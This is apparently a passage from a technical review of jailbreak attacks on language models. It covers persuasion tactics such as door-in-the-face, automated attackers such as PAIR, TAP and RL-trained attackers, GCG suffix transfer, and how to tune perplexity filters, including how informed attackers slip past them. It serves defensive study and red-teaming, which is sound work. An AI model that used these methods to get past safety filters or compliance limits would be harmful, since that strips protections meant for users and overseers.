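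Jordan tested the reverse tactic, door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In each conversation, the model first received an exaggerated version of the smaller request. The smaller request was for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which a model might decline to give but which isn't dangerous.

| Who received the request | Complied when asked directly | Complied after the larger request |
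|---|---|---|
| People in the original 1975 experiment | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The tactic helped with four of the five Anthropic models and clearly backfired on three of the nine models tested. As with humans, all nine models complied more after refusing a request on the same subject than after refusing one on a different subject, so asking for less had some effect. The models differed mainly in how an earlier refusal affected their next answer.

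Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with its own previous turn. Its refusal still covers a smaller piece of the forbidden content, but may not cover an opinion. This fits the results for requests that models had refused in public safety tests. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied with them significantly more often after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5 complied less often, by 13.3 percentage points. When Jordan replaced 265 such requests with requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time, but this isn't a jailbreak because the attacker no longer gets the usable content.

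Comparing models with people therefore suggests tactics to test but is a poor guide to which will work. Door-in-the-face backfires on people who notice it. None of the 5,400 replies that Jordan collected after a larger request mentioned a tactic, although a reply may not mention everything that influenced it. Someone who has just turned down one false story is also likely to be wary of the next, but Zeng and colleagues started a new session after every failure, so the model had no record of it. And a chat model often can't check a claim, as a receptionist could by phoning the inspector's office.

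### Automating the persuasion

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, automated the work of a human attacker with an algorithm called PAIR. It uses one language model as the attacker, a second as the target and a third as the judge. The aim is to find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply to P

The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The search goes as follows:

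1. The attacker model writes a prompt for a given harmful goal. Its instructions suggest one of three approaches: a logical appeal, an endorsement by an authority, or role-play.
2. The target replies. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply together.
4. If the score is 0, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new version.

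Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 of these conversations for each goal, with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals with Vicuna-13B, averaging 10 queries per success, and on 48% with GPT-4, averaging 24. It did badly on Llama-2 (4%) and on two Claude models (3% and 0%). The judge was a guard model that had missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a trial against human labels. Chao and colleagues chose it because it rarely labelled a harmless answer as a jailbreak, so the reported rates are probably too low.

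*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP. At each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator discards revisions that have drifted from the goal, and the rest go to the target model. The method then keeps only the highest-scoring prompts. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no discarding.

PAIR and TAP are optimisation-based attacks like GCG, with the judge's verdict as their score. PAIR can change the whole story between attempts, while GCG swaps a single token. PAIR has no gradient to follow, but it can use the target's reply, which contains information that a score alone lacks. If the reply contains the objection that the inspector in the story has no need for exact quantities, the next version can supply a reason.

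*D-Judge* (2026) shows how much these attacks depend on the target's replies. It presents a defence that rewrites the target's harmless answers so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to the attacker's judge. The attacker then builds on attempts that failed. Rewriting only the first answer in a multi-turn attack substantially reduced the attack's success rate.

Attackers can also train a model for the job instead of relying on instructions. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, did this with reinforcement learning. The attacker model makes several attempts at the same goal, and each attempt gets a score r between 0 and 1. Training then compares each score with the rest of its group:

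advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the last attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others have negative advantages. Training makes the wording of the last attempt more likely and that of the others less likely. The gradients used in this training adjust the attacker's own weights, and the target provides only replies. Another part of the reward is higher for prompts that are coherent and stay with the chosen strategy, which helps to keep the results readable.

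An attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B was trained against GPT-4.1. Before training, it succeeded on about 59% of AdvBench requests when it had up to five turns. After training, it succeeded on 90%, and on 91% of requests from HarmBench, another standard set. Against three smaller models that weren't used in training, its success rate was between 82% and 93%. None of these targets is among the strongest current systems, so the results don't show how often the attacker would succeed against those.

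Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried attacker models whose developers had removed their tendency to refuse. These did poorly, so being willing to write a harmful prompt evidently doesn't make a model good at writing one that works. A version of Llama 3.1 succeeded on 11% to 14% of requests. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B reached 52.5% on AdvBench with several turns, less than the ordinary version reached before any attack training.

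### What a detector has to work with

Zeng and colleagues did not test perplexity filters because their prompts were coherent and scored low on perplexity. They did test several other defences designed for optimised strings. Some of these change the prompt at random, on the theory that an optimised string is brittle and will stop working when altered. Inserting random characters left the success rate on Llama-2 at 92% and reduced the rate on GPT-4 only from 92% to 86%.

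The exact wording matters for persuasive prompts too, though less than for a GCG suffix. Paraphrasing the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama-2 and from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. A faithful paraphrase should have changed little if persuasion depended only on meaning. The paraphrases may have lost some of the persuasive force. Selection may also have played a part, because the attack keeps trying until some wording succeeds, and another wording of the same argument may fail.

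A prompt's harmful aim is a better signal for a detector than its wording. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to reduce each prompt to its core request before the target saw it. A long emotional appeal about the dangers of some device became a plain request for instructions, which GPT-4 refused. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 92% to 2%, though the summariser had been trained on prompts from the first experiment and so had already seen similar styles of persuasion. Summarising prompts also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten, from 8.97 to 6.65. A filter could instead use the summary only to decide whether to block a prompt, and pass the original text to the model if it is allowed. The model would then see the full detail, but the filter would still make mistakes about what to block.

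Telling GPT-4 not to be easily persuaded reduced the success rate of persuasive jailbreaks to 38%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. On GPT-3.5, the same instruction cut the success rate of GCG strings from 86% to 0%. Zeng and colleagues took this to suggest that optimised strings may be a kind of persuasion. But these strings are fragile, and adding any text to the model's instructions might have stopped them from working. A comparison with a neutral instruction would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

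The framing is sometimes recognisable as well. Attackers trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues settled on a narrow set of framings, which a classifier could presumably learn, but this may not help much against other people's prompts. When the researchers trained a target model alongside such an attacker, its rate of harmful answers fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of older role-play jailbreaks. A filter that blocked a framing outright would also stop honest users, such as inspectors asking about allergens or novelists writing about crime.

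When an attack escalates over several messages, even the harmful aim may be absent from any one message. A filter that scores each message separately can pass them all, and Crescendo exploits this weakness. A filter that checks the whole conversation has a chance of detecting the escalation. A probe trained only on single messages may still miss it, because the activations at the end of a Crescendo attack resemble those for harmless text.

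## Access, cost, transfer and success: comparing the two

Most leading AI providers keep their models' weights private, so their risk from gradient attacks depends on whether a suffix computed on one model also works on another. The evidence on this has changed since 2023, and it supports different advice for open and closed models.

### Access, computation and skill

Some optimisation-based attacks work without full access to the model. RAILS, the method in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), makes random local changes to a string and uses only the raw scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. An interface that reveals these scores may therefore give an attacker something to optimise against, even if the weights stay private.

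In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute each attack used by counting arithmetic operations, including those of any attacker model and the judge. They ran GCG, PAIR and a set of eight ready-made templates on 200 HarmBench requests. Most of the templates use role-play or instructions about the reply, but two use base64, so the last column below doesn't measure persuasion alone. Each cell gives the average number of operations per request, in trillions, needed to reach a 50% success rate, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

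| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20; 99% | 16; 99% | 8; 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174; 81% | 34; 97% | 13; 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400; 73% | 39; 97% | 23; 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached; 36% | 31; 98% | 21; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189; 67% | 45; 75% | 25; 83% |

GCG takes little more compute than PAIR on the smallest model, but ten times as much on the 7B model. GCG tests 128 candidates on the target at each step, which takes more compute when the target is larger, while PAIR needs only one reply. GCG ran for only ten steps here, compared with 500 originally, so an attacker who ran it for longer would have a higher success rate than the ones reported here. GCG is still practical to run, taking 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for all 200 requests, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for the other attacks.

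SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The last two rows show that this training made PAIR less successful but nearly doubled the success rate of GCG. A developer who tested only readable attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the greater vulnerability to GCG.

Researchers publish working code for both kinds of attack, so neither takes much original skill. However, a GCG attacker must be able to run a model on a suitable GPU. Readable attacks depend more on the writer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, TAP worked better when a stronger model wrote the prompts, and some safety-trained models refused to write them.

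That study also compared the two approaches on agents, which are models that operate tools such as email and banking software. TAP made an agent based on Qwen3-4B carry out the attacker's instruction in 45.2% of attempts, and GCG did so in 24.1%. The researchers attribute GCG's lower rate to its unstable search under a reasonable budget. They tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but their measure of success is unusually reliable because a program checked whether the agent had sent the email or moved the money.

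### Reuse across requests

An attack can succeed less often when many requests share one suffix. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used a newer gradient method to compute one suffix for 50 requests at a time. On Mistral-7B, the shared suffixes succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 60% when each request had its own. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 12.5% and 20.5%. The suffixes were tested on the same requests used to compute them, so the figures don't show how well they would work on new ones.

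*AnchorRep* (2026) did test whether GCG suffixes, each made for a single request to Mistral-7B, worked on new requests. Suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of cybercrime requests, 79% of requests about other illegal acts and 100% of requests for misinformation, so their reusability evidently didn't depend on similarity of topic.

More surprisingly, suffixes that scored poorly on their own request worked better on other requests than suffixes that scored well. Those with a loss of 1.5 or more worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. A long search may fit a suffix too closely to one request. Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect in transfer between models in 2023, when success on closed models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall. In the newer experiment, even suffixes from ten-step searches worked 30% of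 the time, though it used only eight test requests and one weakly protected model.

Persuasive prompts vary more in how easily they can be reused. An attacker can put a new request into an old role-play frame, but a false reason usually has to suit the request. For example, claiming to be a kitchen inspector doesn't obviously explain a request for a knitting pattern. Rewriting the reason takes little effort if a language model does it.

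### The 2023 claim of transfer and the 2024 test

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. Without a suffix, 1.8% of the requests succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 8.0% on GPT-4. The better of two suffixes from Vicuna raised these rates to 34.3% and 34.5%. When the attacker could try several suffixes on each request and needed only one to work, the rates were 86.6% and 46.9%. On Claude 2, the rate was only 2.1% even with several suffixes. Many readers concluded from these results that anyone could compute a suffix on a small open model and use it on any other model.

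Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They used GCG's original settings and three of its original combinations of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each combination, they computed three suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests, allowing up to 24 hours per run. A guard model judged the answers. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain requests, counted any fall as zero, and averaged the three results.

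The average rise in success rate was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B were vulnerable to some of the suffixes. When Meade and colleagues used Llama 2 as the source, suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between its 7B and 13B versions. This was partly because the suffixes GCG optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average.

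Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes works shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, while averaging over separate runs shows how likely one run of GCG is to produce a suffix that transfers. Meade and colleagues accept that transferable suffixes exist but dispute that GCG finds them reliably.

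They also linked resistance to how the models were trained. The three resistant families had gone through preference alignment, while models that had learned to refuse only from example answers were much easier to attack. This difference would not have shown up in a test with plain requests. Saferpaca-7B, which learned only from example answers, gave harmful answers to about 2% of plain requests, and the preference-aligned Starling-7B-β did so for about 1%, but suffixes transferred readily to Saferpaca and hardly at all to Starling.

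Later evidence makes it hard to credit preference alignment itself for resistance to suffixes. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked a single 8B model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. Ten steps of GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after training on example answers, and on 52% after preference alignment. They attacked each stage directly instead of transferring suffixes to it, so their result doesn't quite contradict the earlier study. Still, the type of training a model received isn't enough reason for a defender to assume it is safe from suffixes.

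### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. On each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starts for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other requests.

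Their main measure uses the refusal direction, which comes from a model's activations. They averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is a list of numbers that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". Adding it to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse. If a is the activation at the end of the request, then

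push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v

If the first product is 5 and the suffix lowers the second to 2, the push is 3. A bigger push means the suffix has moved the model further from refusal.

Push strongly predicted success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. On Llama 3.2, that would raise a 10% chance of success to about 29%. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success, which agrees with the results across topics in *AnchorRep*.

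Ball and colleagues also measured how far a suffix moved the activations in directions unrelated to refusal. When all the factors were analysed together, this shift made success more likely on two models and less likely on the other two. Requests that already lay further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the models, and this was the most important factor on Vicuna.

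Ball and colleagues tested whether push causes transfer by rewarding push in GCG's objective. On Llama 3.2, the average success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% when the reward was too large. This is some evidence of a causal link, but the effect is small in absolute terms.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5 suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, but there were too few successes in the other direction to analyse.

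### Why text can transfer when internal changes don't

Gradient attacks depend on a model's weights, which differ from one model to the next, yet some of the suffixes they produce also work on other models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by distinguishing attacks on the input from attacks on a model's internal representation of it.

Suppose two models compute the same two numbers, a and b, from any text, and both output a. The first model stores the numbers in the order (a, b) and the second stores them as (b, a). Their outputs are always equal, so any text that works as an attack on the first also works on the second. But if an attacker directly adds 3 to the first stored number in each model, the first model's output rises by 3 while the second's stays the same, because its first stored number is b.

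Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that if a random rotation relates the two models' representations, and each representation has H numbers, the best internal attack on the first model keeps on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its strength on the second. With 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

In one experiment on language models, researchers optimised 80 embeddings that were fed directly into a model, bypassing its vocabulary. These could jailbreak the model they were optimised on but almost never worked on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model, which included the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning on three datasets. Representations in these versions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independent models.

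Gupta and colleagues also optimised GCG text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, without images, and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix, and appeared higher on models built around the same language model. This range is consistent with the theory, which assumes that both models respond identically to every text. Real models don't, so the theory explains why text attacks can transfer but doesn't predict that a particular one will.

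### Transfer to newer models

Suffixes still work much better on GPT-3.5 than on its successors. Xu and colleagues optimised a TAO-Attack suffix on Vicuna-7B that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. Biswas and colleagues succeeded on about 20% of requests to GPT-3.5 and reported "limited success" on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models. The two GPT-3.5 figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different requests and tests for success.

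In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, suffixes also failed to transfer from small open models to GPT-5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded in about 5% of attempts. This is among the most relevant evidence for closed models, although GPT-5 is more than a year old and the attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

A failed transfer may reflect the source model as much as the target. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on existing suffixes to produce new ones. It also reports testing a comparison method on GPT-4o, where success depended sharply on which models had supplied the training suffixes. An attacker can also optimise against several models at once, but gradient methods usually require all of them to divide text into the same tokens. RAILS removes that restriction, so attackers can choose from more source models.

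Persuasive prompts transfer imperfectly too. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took conversations that had worked on one open model and replayed them on others. Some transferred, but many that had worked on weaker models failed on the largest one. The paper suggests that attacks found on larger open models may transfer more widely. Imperfect transfer matters less for persuasive attacks than for gradient attacks, because the attacker can usually adapt the prompt by talking to the target model directly.

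### Defending an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can run the model without the company's filter, however good that filter is. They can also remove the safety training. Meade and colleagues cite four studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model's answers more harmful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", another way to remove a model's safety constraints. Before releasing the weights, the company therefore has to consider what the model could help someone do without any safeguards.

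The situation is different when a shop builds a customer assistant on the same open weights and lets it issue refunds. The attacker's own copy of the model can't issue the shop's refunds, so the attacker has to get past the shop's filter. But because that copy has the same weights as the assistant, the attacker can optimise a string on it without relying on transfer or sending queries that the shop might notice. A detector for optimised strings is most useful in this case. The shop should prepare at least as carefully for readable attacks, because these did better than GCG even on open models.

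Fine-tuning the assistant on the shop's own data may not protect it much. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 that Gupta and colleagues tested stayed similar enough to the original that even internal attacks transferred. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between base models and versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. But those adapted models appear to have been trained with the paper's own defence against suffixes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would help.

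### Defending a closed model behind an interface

A provider that keeps its weights private prevents attackers from computing gradients on the model or editing out its refusals. Selling fine-tuning as a service gives attackers some of this access, as Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o shows. Otherwise, an attacker has to use a persuasive jailbreak or a string optimised on another model.

Attackers are more likely to use persuasion than gradient attacks, because it costs less and each reply helps them improve the next attempt. However, the provider can see repeated attempts and close the account. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its models. A success rate of 5% per attempt is dangerous if attempts are unlimited, so limits on repeated attempts matter as well as filters.

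Optimised strings are a smaller threat to this provider than persuasive jailbreaks, but it can't dismiss them because one test attack failed. Whether a string transfers depends on the model it was optimised on, so the provider should try strings from several open models, including ones that are hard to jailbreak and any it has published. A filter for these strings is worth having if it is cheap and blocks few honest users, but it shouldn't take resources away from detecting persuasion.

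| | Gradient attack | Persuasive jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of the target, or of a model from which the string transfers | A way to send text; replies help |
| Computation | High, and grows with the size of the model | None by hand; low to moderate when automated |
| Skill | Running published code on a GPU | Writing well, or using a capable attacker model |
| Reuse across requests | Often works unchanged | Role-play frames often reusable; false reasons usually need rewriting |
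| Transfer across models | Uneven between open models, poor to newer closed ones | Partial, but the attacker can adapt the prompt on the target |
| Readability | Usually gibberish beside a plain request | Ordinary language |
| Success on Qwen2.5-7B in ten steps | 73% (GCG) | 97% (PAIR) |

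## Setting up a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how hard each incoming prompt is to predict, and flags prompts that score above a threshold. GCG's gibberish suffixes are an obvious target, but many harmless prompts are also hard to predict, and most of the setup work is keeping the filter from flagging them.

### Turning token probabilities into a score

The scoring model goes through the prompt from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's cost, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 5% costs about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 costs about 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cost. For a prompt of n tokens, w₁ to w_n,

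perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_n | w₁, …, w_{n−1})] )

If every token has a loss (negative log-probability) of 3 nats, the perplexity is e³, or about 20. This is the same perplexity as choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity rises with average loss, so an operator can set the threshold on either. Jain and colleagues set theirs on average loss.

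The division by n is easy to overlook. Jain and colleagues omit it from their first formula but include it in the one for their filter. Without it, 100 ordinary tokens would score 300 nats and a twenty-token suffix on its own would score only 200, so the filter would mostly measure length.

Very short prompts need separate handling. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, got no valid score for 33 different messages consisting of one word, letter or number, such as "Yes", "thanks" and "continue". If the model only scores tokens that follow another token, a one-token prompt has no scores to average, so its perplexity is undefined. In most programming languages, any comparison with an undefined number is false, so a filter that flags scores above the threshold will let the message through, while one that accepts only scores below the threshold will block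 it. Scoring the message together with the earlier conversation avoids the problem, and a reply like "Yes" only makes sense in that context.

### Choosing the scoring model

Jain and colleagues used the protected model itself to score prompts. A model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt, so a careful implementation might need no extra computation, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in the Google DeepMind study *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

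The alternative is to compute perplexity with a separate model. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that papers on attacks typically use the target model, while papers on defences more often use one strong model for all prompts, so that the scores are on the same scale. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, specifies a larger version of GPT-2. A company that rents its main model and can't see the probabilities can also use a separate scorer. However, an old, small scorer may poorly predict text that a current model handles easily, such as code or languages other than English, and so raise more false alarms.

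A perplexity threshold applies only to the model used to set it. Boreiko and colleagues criticise perplexity from neural language models partly because the values aren't comparable across models. Models divide text into different tokens and give them different probabilities, so the same prompt might score 40 on one model and 90 on another. Boreiko and colleagues propose using an n-gram model instead, which estimates probabilities by counting how often short runs of tokens occur in a large body of text. *LatentBreak* (2025) compared scoring models and found that they also differ in how clearly an optimised string stands out from the text around it. An operator who replaces the scoring model therefore has to set the threshold again and retest the filter.

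### Whole prompts and windows

Suppose that ordinary tokens cost 3 nats each and the tokens of an optimised suffix cost 10 nats each. Scored separately, the ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and the suffix has one of 22,026. If a 100-token prompt ends in a twenty-token suffix, the average cost is

(80 × 3 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 4.4 nats

and the perplexity is 81. If the same suffix ends a 1,000-token prompt, the average cost is

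(980 × 3 + 20 × 10) / 1,000 = 3.14 nats

and the perplexity is 23. Honest prompts differ from one another by far more than the gap between 20 and 23, so no usable threshold would detect the suffix in the longer prompt.

Some real attacks are long enough for this to matter. *LatentBreak* describes one that combines a suffix of about 25 tokens with a template of about 500. At the per-token losses assumed here, the whole prompt would have a perplexity of about 28.

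A windowed filter computes the perplexity of short stretches of the prompt and compares the highest with the threshold. A ten-token window inside the suffix scores 22,026 in both prompts, however much ordinary text comes before it. Jain and colleagues split prompts into consecutive chunks. A twenty-token suffix always fills at least one chunk of ten, but a ten-token string can straddle a boundary with five tokens on each side, so neither chunk scores above 665. A sliding window, which moves one token at a time, would still score that string at 22,026.

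Choosing the window length involves a compromise. The table below gives the highest sliding-window score for three cases. The first is harmless text containing one very rare word with a surprisal of 15 nats, and the other two are optimised strings of different lengths. The surrounding tokens each have a surprisal of 3 nats.

| Window length | One rare word | 5-token string | 20-token string |
|---|---|---|---|
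| 2 tokens | 8,103 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 5 tokens | 221 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 10 tokens | 67 | 665 | 22,026 |
| 20 tokens | 37 | 116 | 22,026 |
| 50 tokens | 26 | 40 | 330 |

A two-token window would flag prompts that contain unusual surnames, but a fifty-token window dilutes the adversarial string almost as much as scoring the whole prompt does. Jain and colleagues tried several lengths and found that ten tokens worked best on average, while Shi and colleagues got their best results with twenty. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* instead evaluates individual tokens by how well a model predicts them and by their context.

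Checking text in windows also makes false alarms more likely for long prompts. If each ten-token window of harmless text had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt split into 100 non-overlapping windows would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest window perplexity in each prompt, and check separately how often long prompts exceed it.

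### Setting the threshold

The operator measures the perplexity of a sample of harmless prompts that resembles the service's real traffic, then picks a threshold that only an acceptable share of them exceeds. With 10,000 prompts and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Because only ten prompts are above it, another sample of the same size could easily have six or fifteen, so the false positive rate needs checking on fresh data. Any attacks left in the sample by mistake will push the threshold up.

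In 2023, Jain and colleagues instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that a harmful request would pass unless someone had added a suffix. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. They then tested both filters on GCG prompts and on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for measuring how helpful a model is. Each of five models computed the perplexity of its own prompts.

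| Model | GCG success with no filter | GCG prompts that passed: whole / windowed | Ordinary prompts flagged: whole / windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% / 0% | 11.06% / 14.78% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% / 0% | 2.73% / 3.85% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% / 0% | 5.71% / 16.15% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% / 0% | 4.35% / 2.48% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% / 0% | 7.58% / 7.08% |

The filters stopped almost every GCG prompt, including those that wouldn't have worked anyway. They also flagged many ordinary prompts, on average 6.29% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.87% for the windowed one.

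Much of that second problem may come from the way Jain and colleagues set the threshold. AdvBench requests are mostly short, plain English sentences, so their highest score is a poor guide to how high a harmless prompt containing code or a table might score. That highest score also depends on the single request a given model predicts worst, which could explain why the windowed filter flagged 2% of ordinary prompts on one model and 16% on another. Basing the threshold on harmless traffic would have let them choose the false positive rate in advance. The experiment doesn't show how many GCG prompts the filters would still have detected at a false positive rate of, say, 0.1%.

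### When the attacker knows about the filter

To test an attacker who adds a perplexity term to the search, Jain and colleagues changed GCG's loss to

L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_perplexity

where L_target is the usual loss on the affirmative opening and L_perplexity is lower for more predictable text. At α = 0 this is ordinary GCG, and at α = 1 the search ignores the jailbreak altogether. They tried six values on 100 AdvBench requests.

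With α at 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that setting, the attack already worked only about as often as the harmful request on its own. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter withstood even an informed attacker, at least with the search methods of the time.

Their experiment with shorter suffixes makes this conclusion look somewhat generous. Keeping α at 0.1, they compared three lengths:

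| Suffix length | Average attack success | Passed the ten-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The ten-token suffix was both the most effective and the hardest to detect. Its 52% success rate is a real gain, since harmful requests without a suffix worked only 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would have done both, compared with about 5% of the twenty-token ones. A 17% rate is enough for an attacker who can run the search several times.

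### Using prompt length as a second signal

Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce false alarms by taking prompt length into account. They collected 1,407 prompts from GCG runs on Vicuna-7B, 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations, exam-style questions and requests about code.

Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and the rest scored above 200, except those that still had GCG's starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks. Those prompts scored below 18, because once a few exclamation marks have appeared, the next one is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas didn't count them as attacks, since they had no effect on the model.

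Some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing foreign words, code, mathematics, misspellings or unusual symbols. A short text has few ordinary tokens to balance an odd one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which also used GPT-2, gives a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Alon and Kamfonas's best single threshold was 997, so a filter using it would flag the second sentence because of one extra letter.

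GCG prompts are longer than these because the suffix follows a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and can learn a rule such as "high perplexity is suspicious unless the prompt is very short".

They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that the filter flags):

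F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

This gives recall more weight, on the view that missing an attack is worse than flagging an honest prompt.

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier detected 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Given the four misses, an F2 score of 99.1% implies at most one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, a far lower rate than those Jain and colleagues reported.

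However, this was a fairly easy test, because the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and the same GCG runs, and every GCG attack was a short request with a suffix of about twenty tokens. The classifier also uses the perplexity of the whole prompt, so it has the dilution problem described above. A 1,000-token prompt ending in such a suffix would have a similar perplexity and length to a long harmless text. Replacing whole-prompt perplexity with the highest window score might help, but Alon and Kamfonas didn't test this.

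NeMo Guardrails combines the two signals differently, by dividing a prompt's length by its perplexity. According to NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, it flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold, which the documentation sets at 89.79. This check flags long, predictable texts, whereas a normal perplexity filter flags unpredictable ones. Long role-play jailbreaks may trigger the check, but so may contracts and essays that honest users paste in. A second check flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end is above 1,845.65. This suits adversarial suffixes because a long request in the middle can't dilute the score, but the check could miss an optimised string in the middle. An operator should test both thresholds on local traffic before relying on them.

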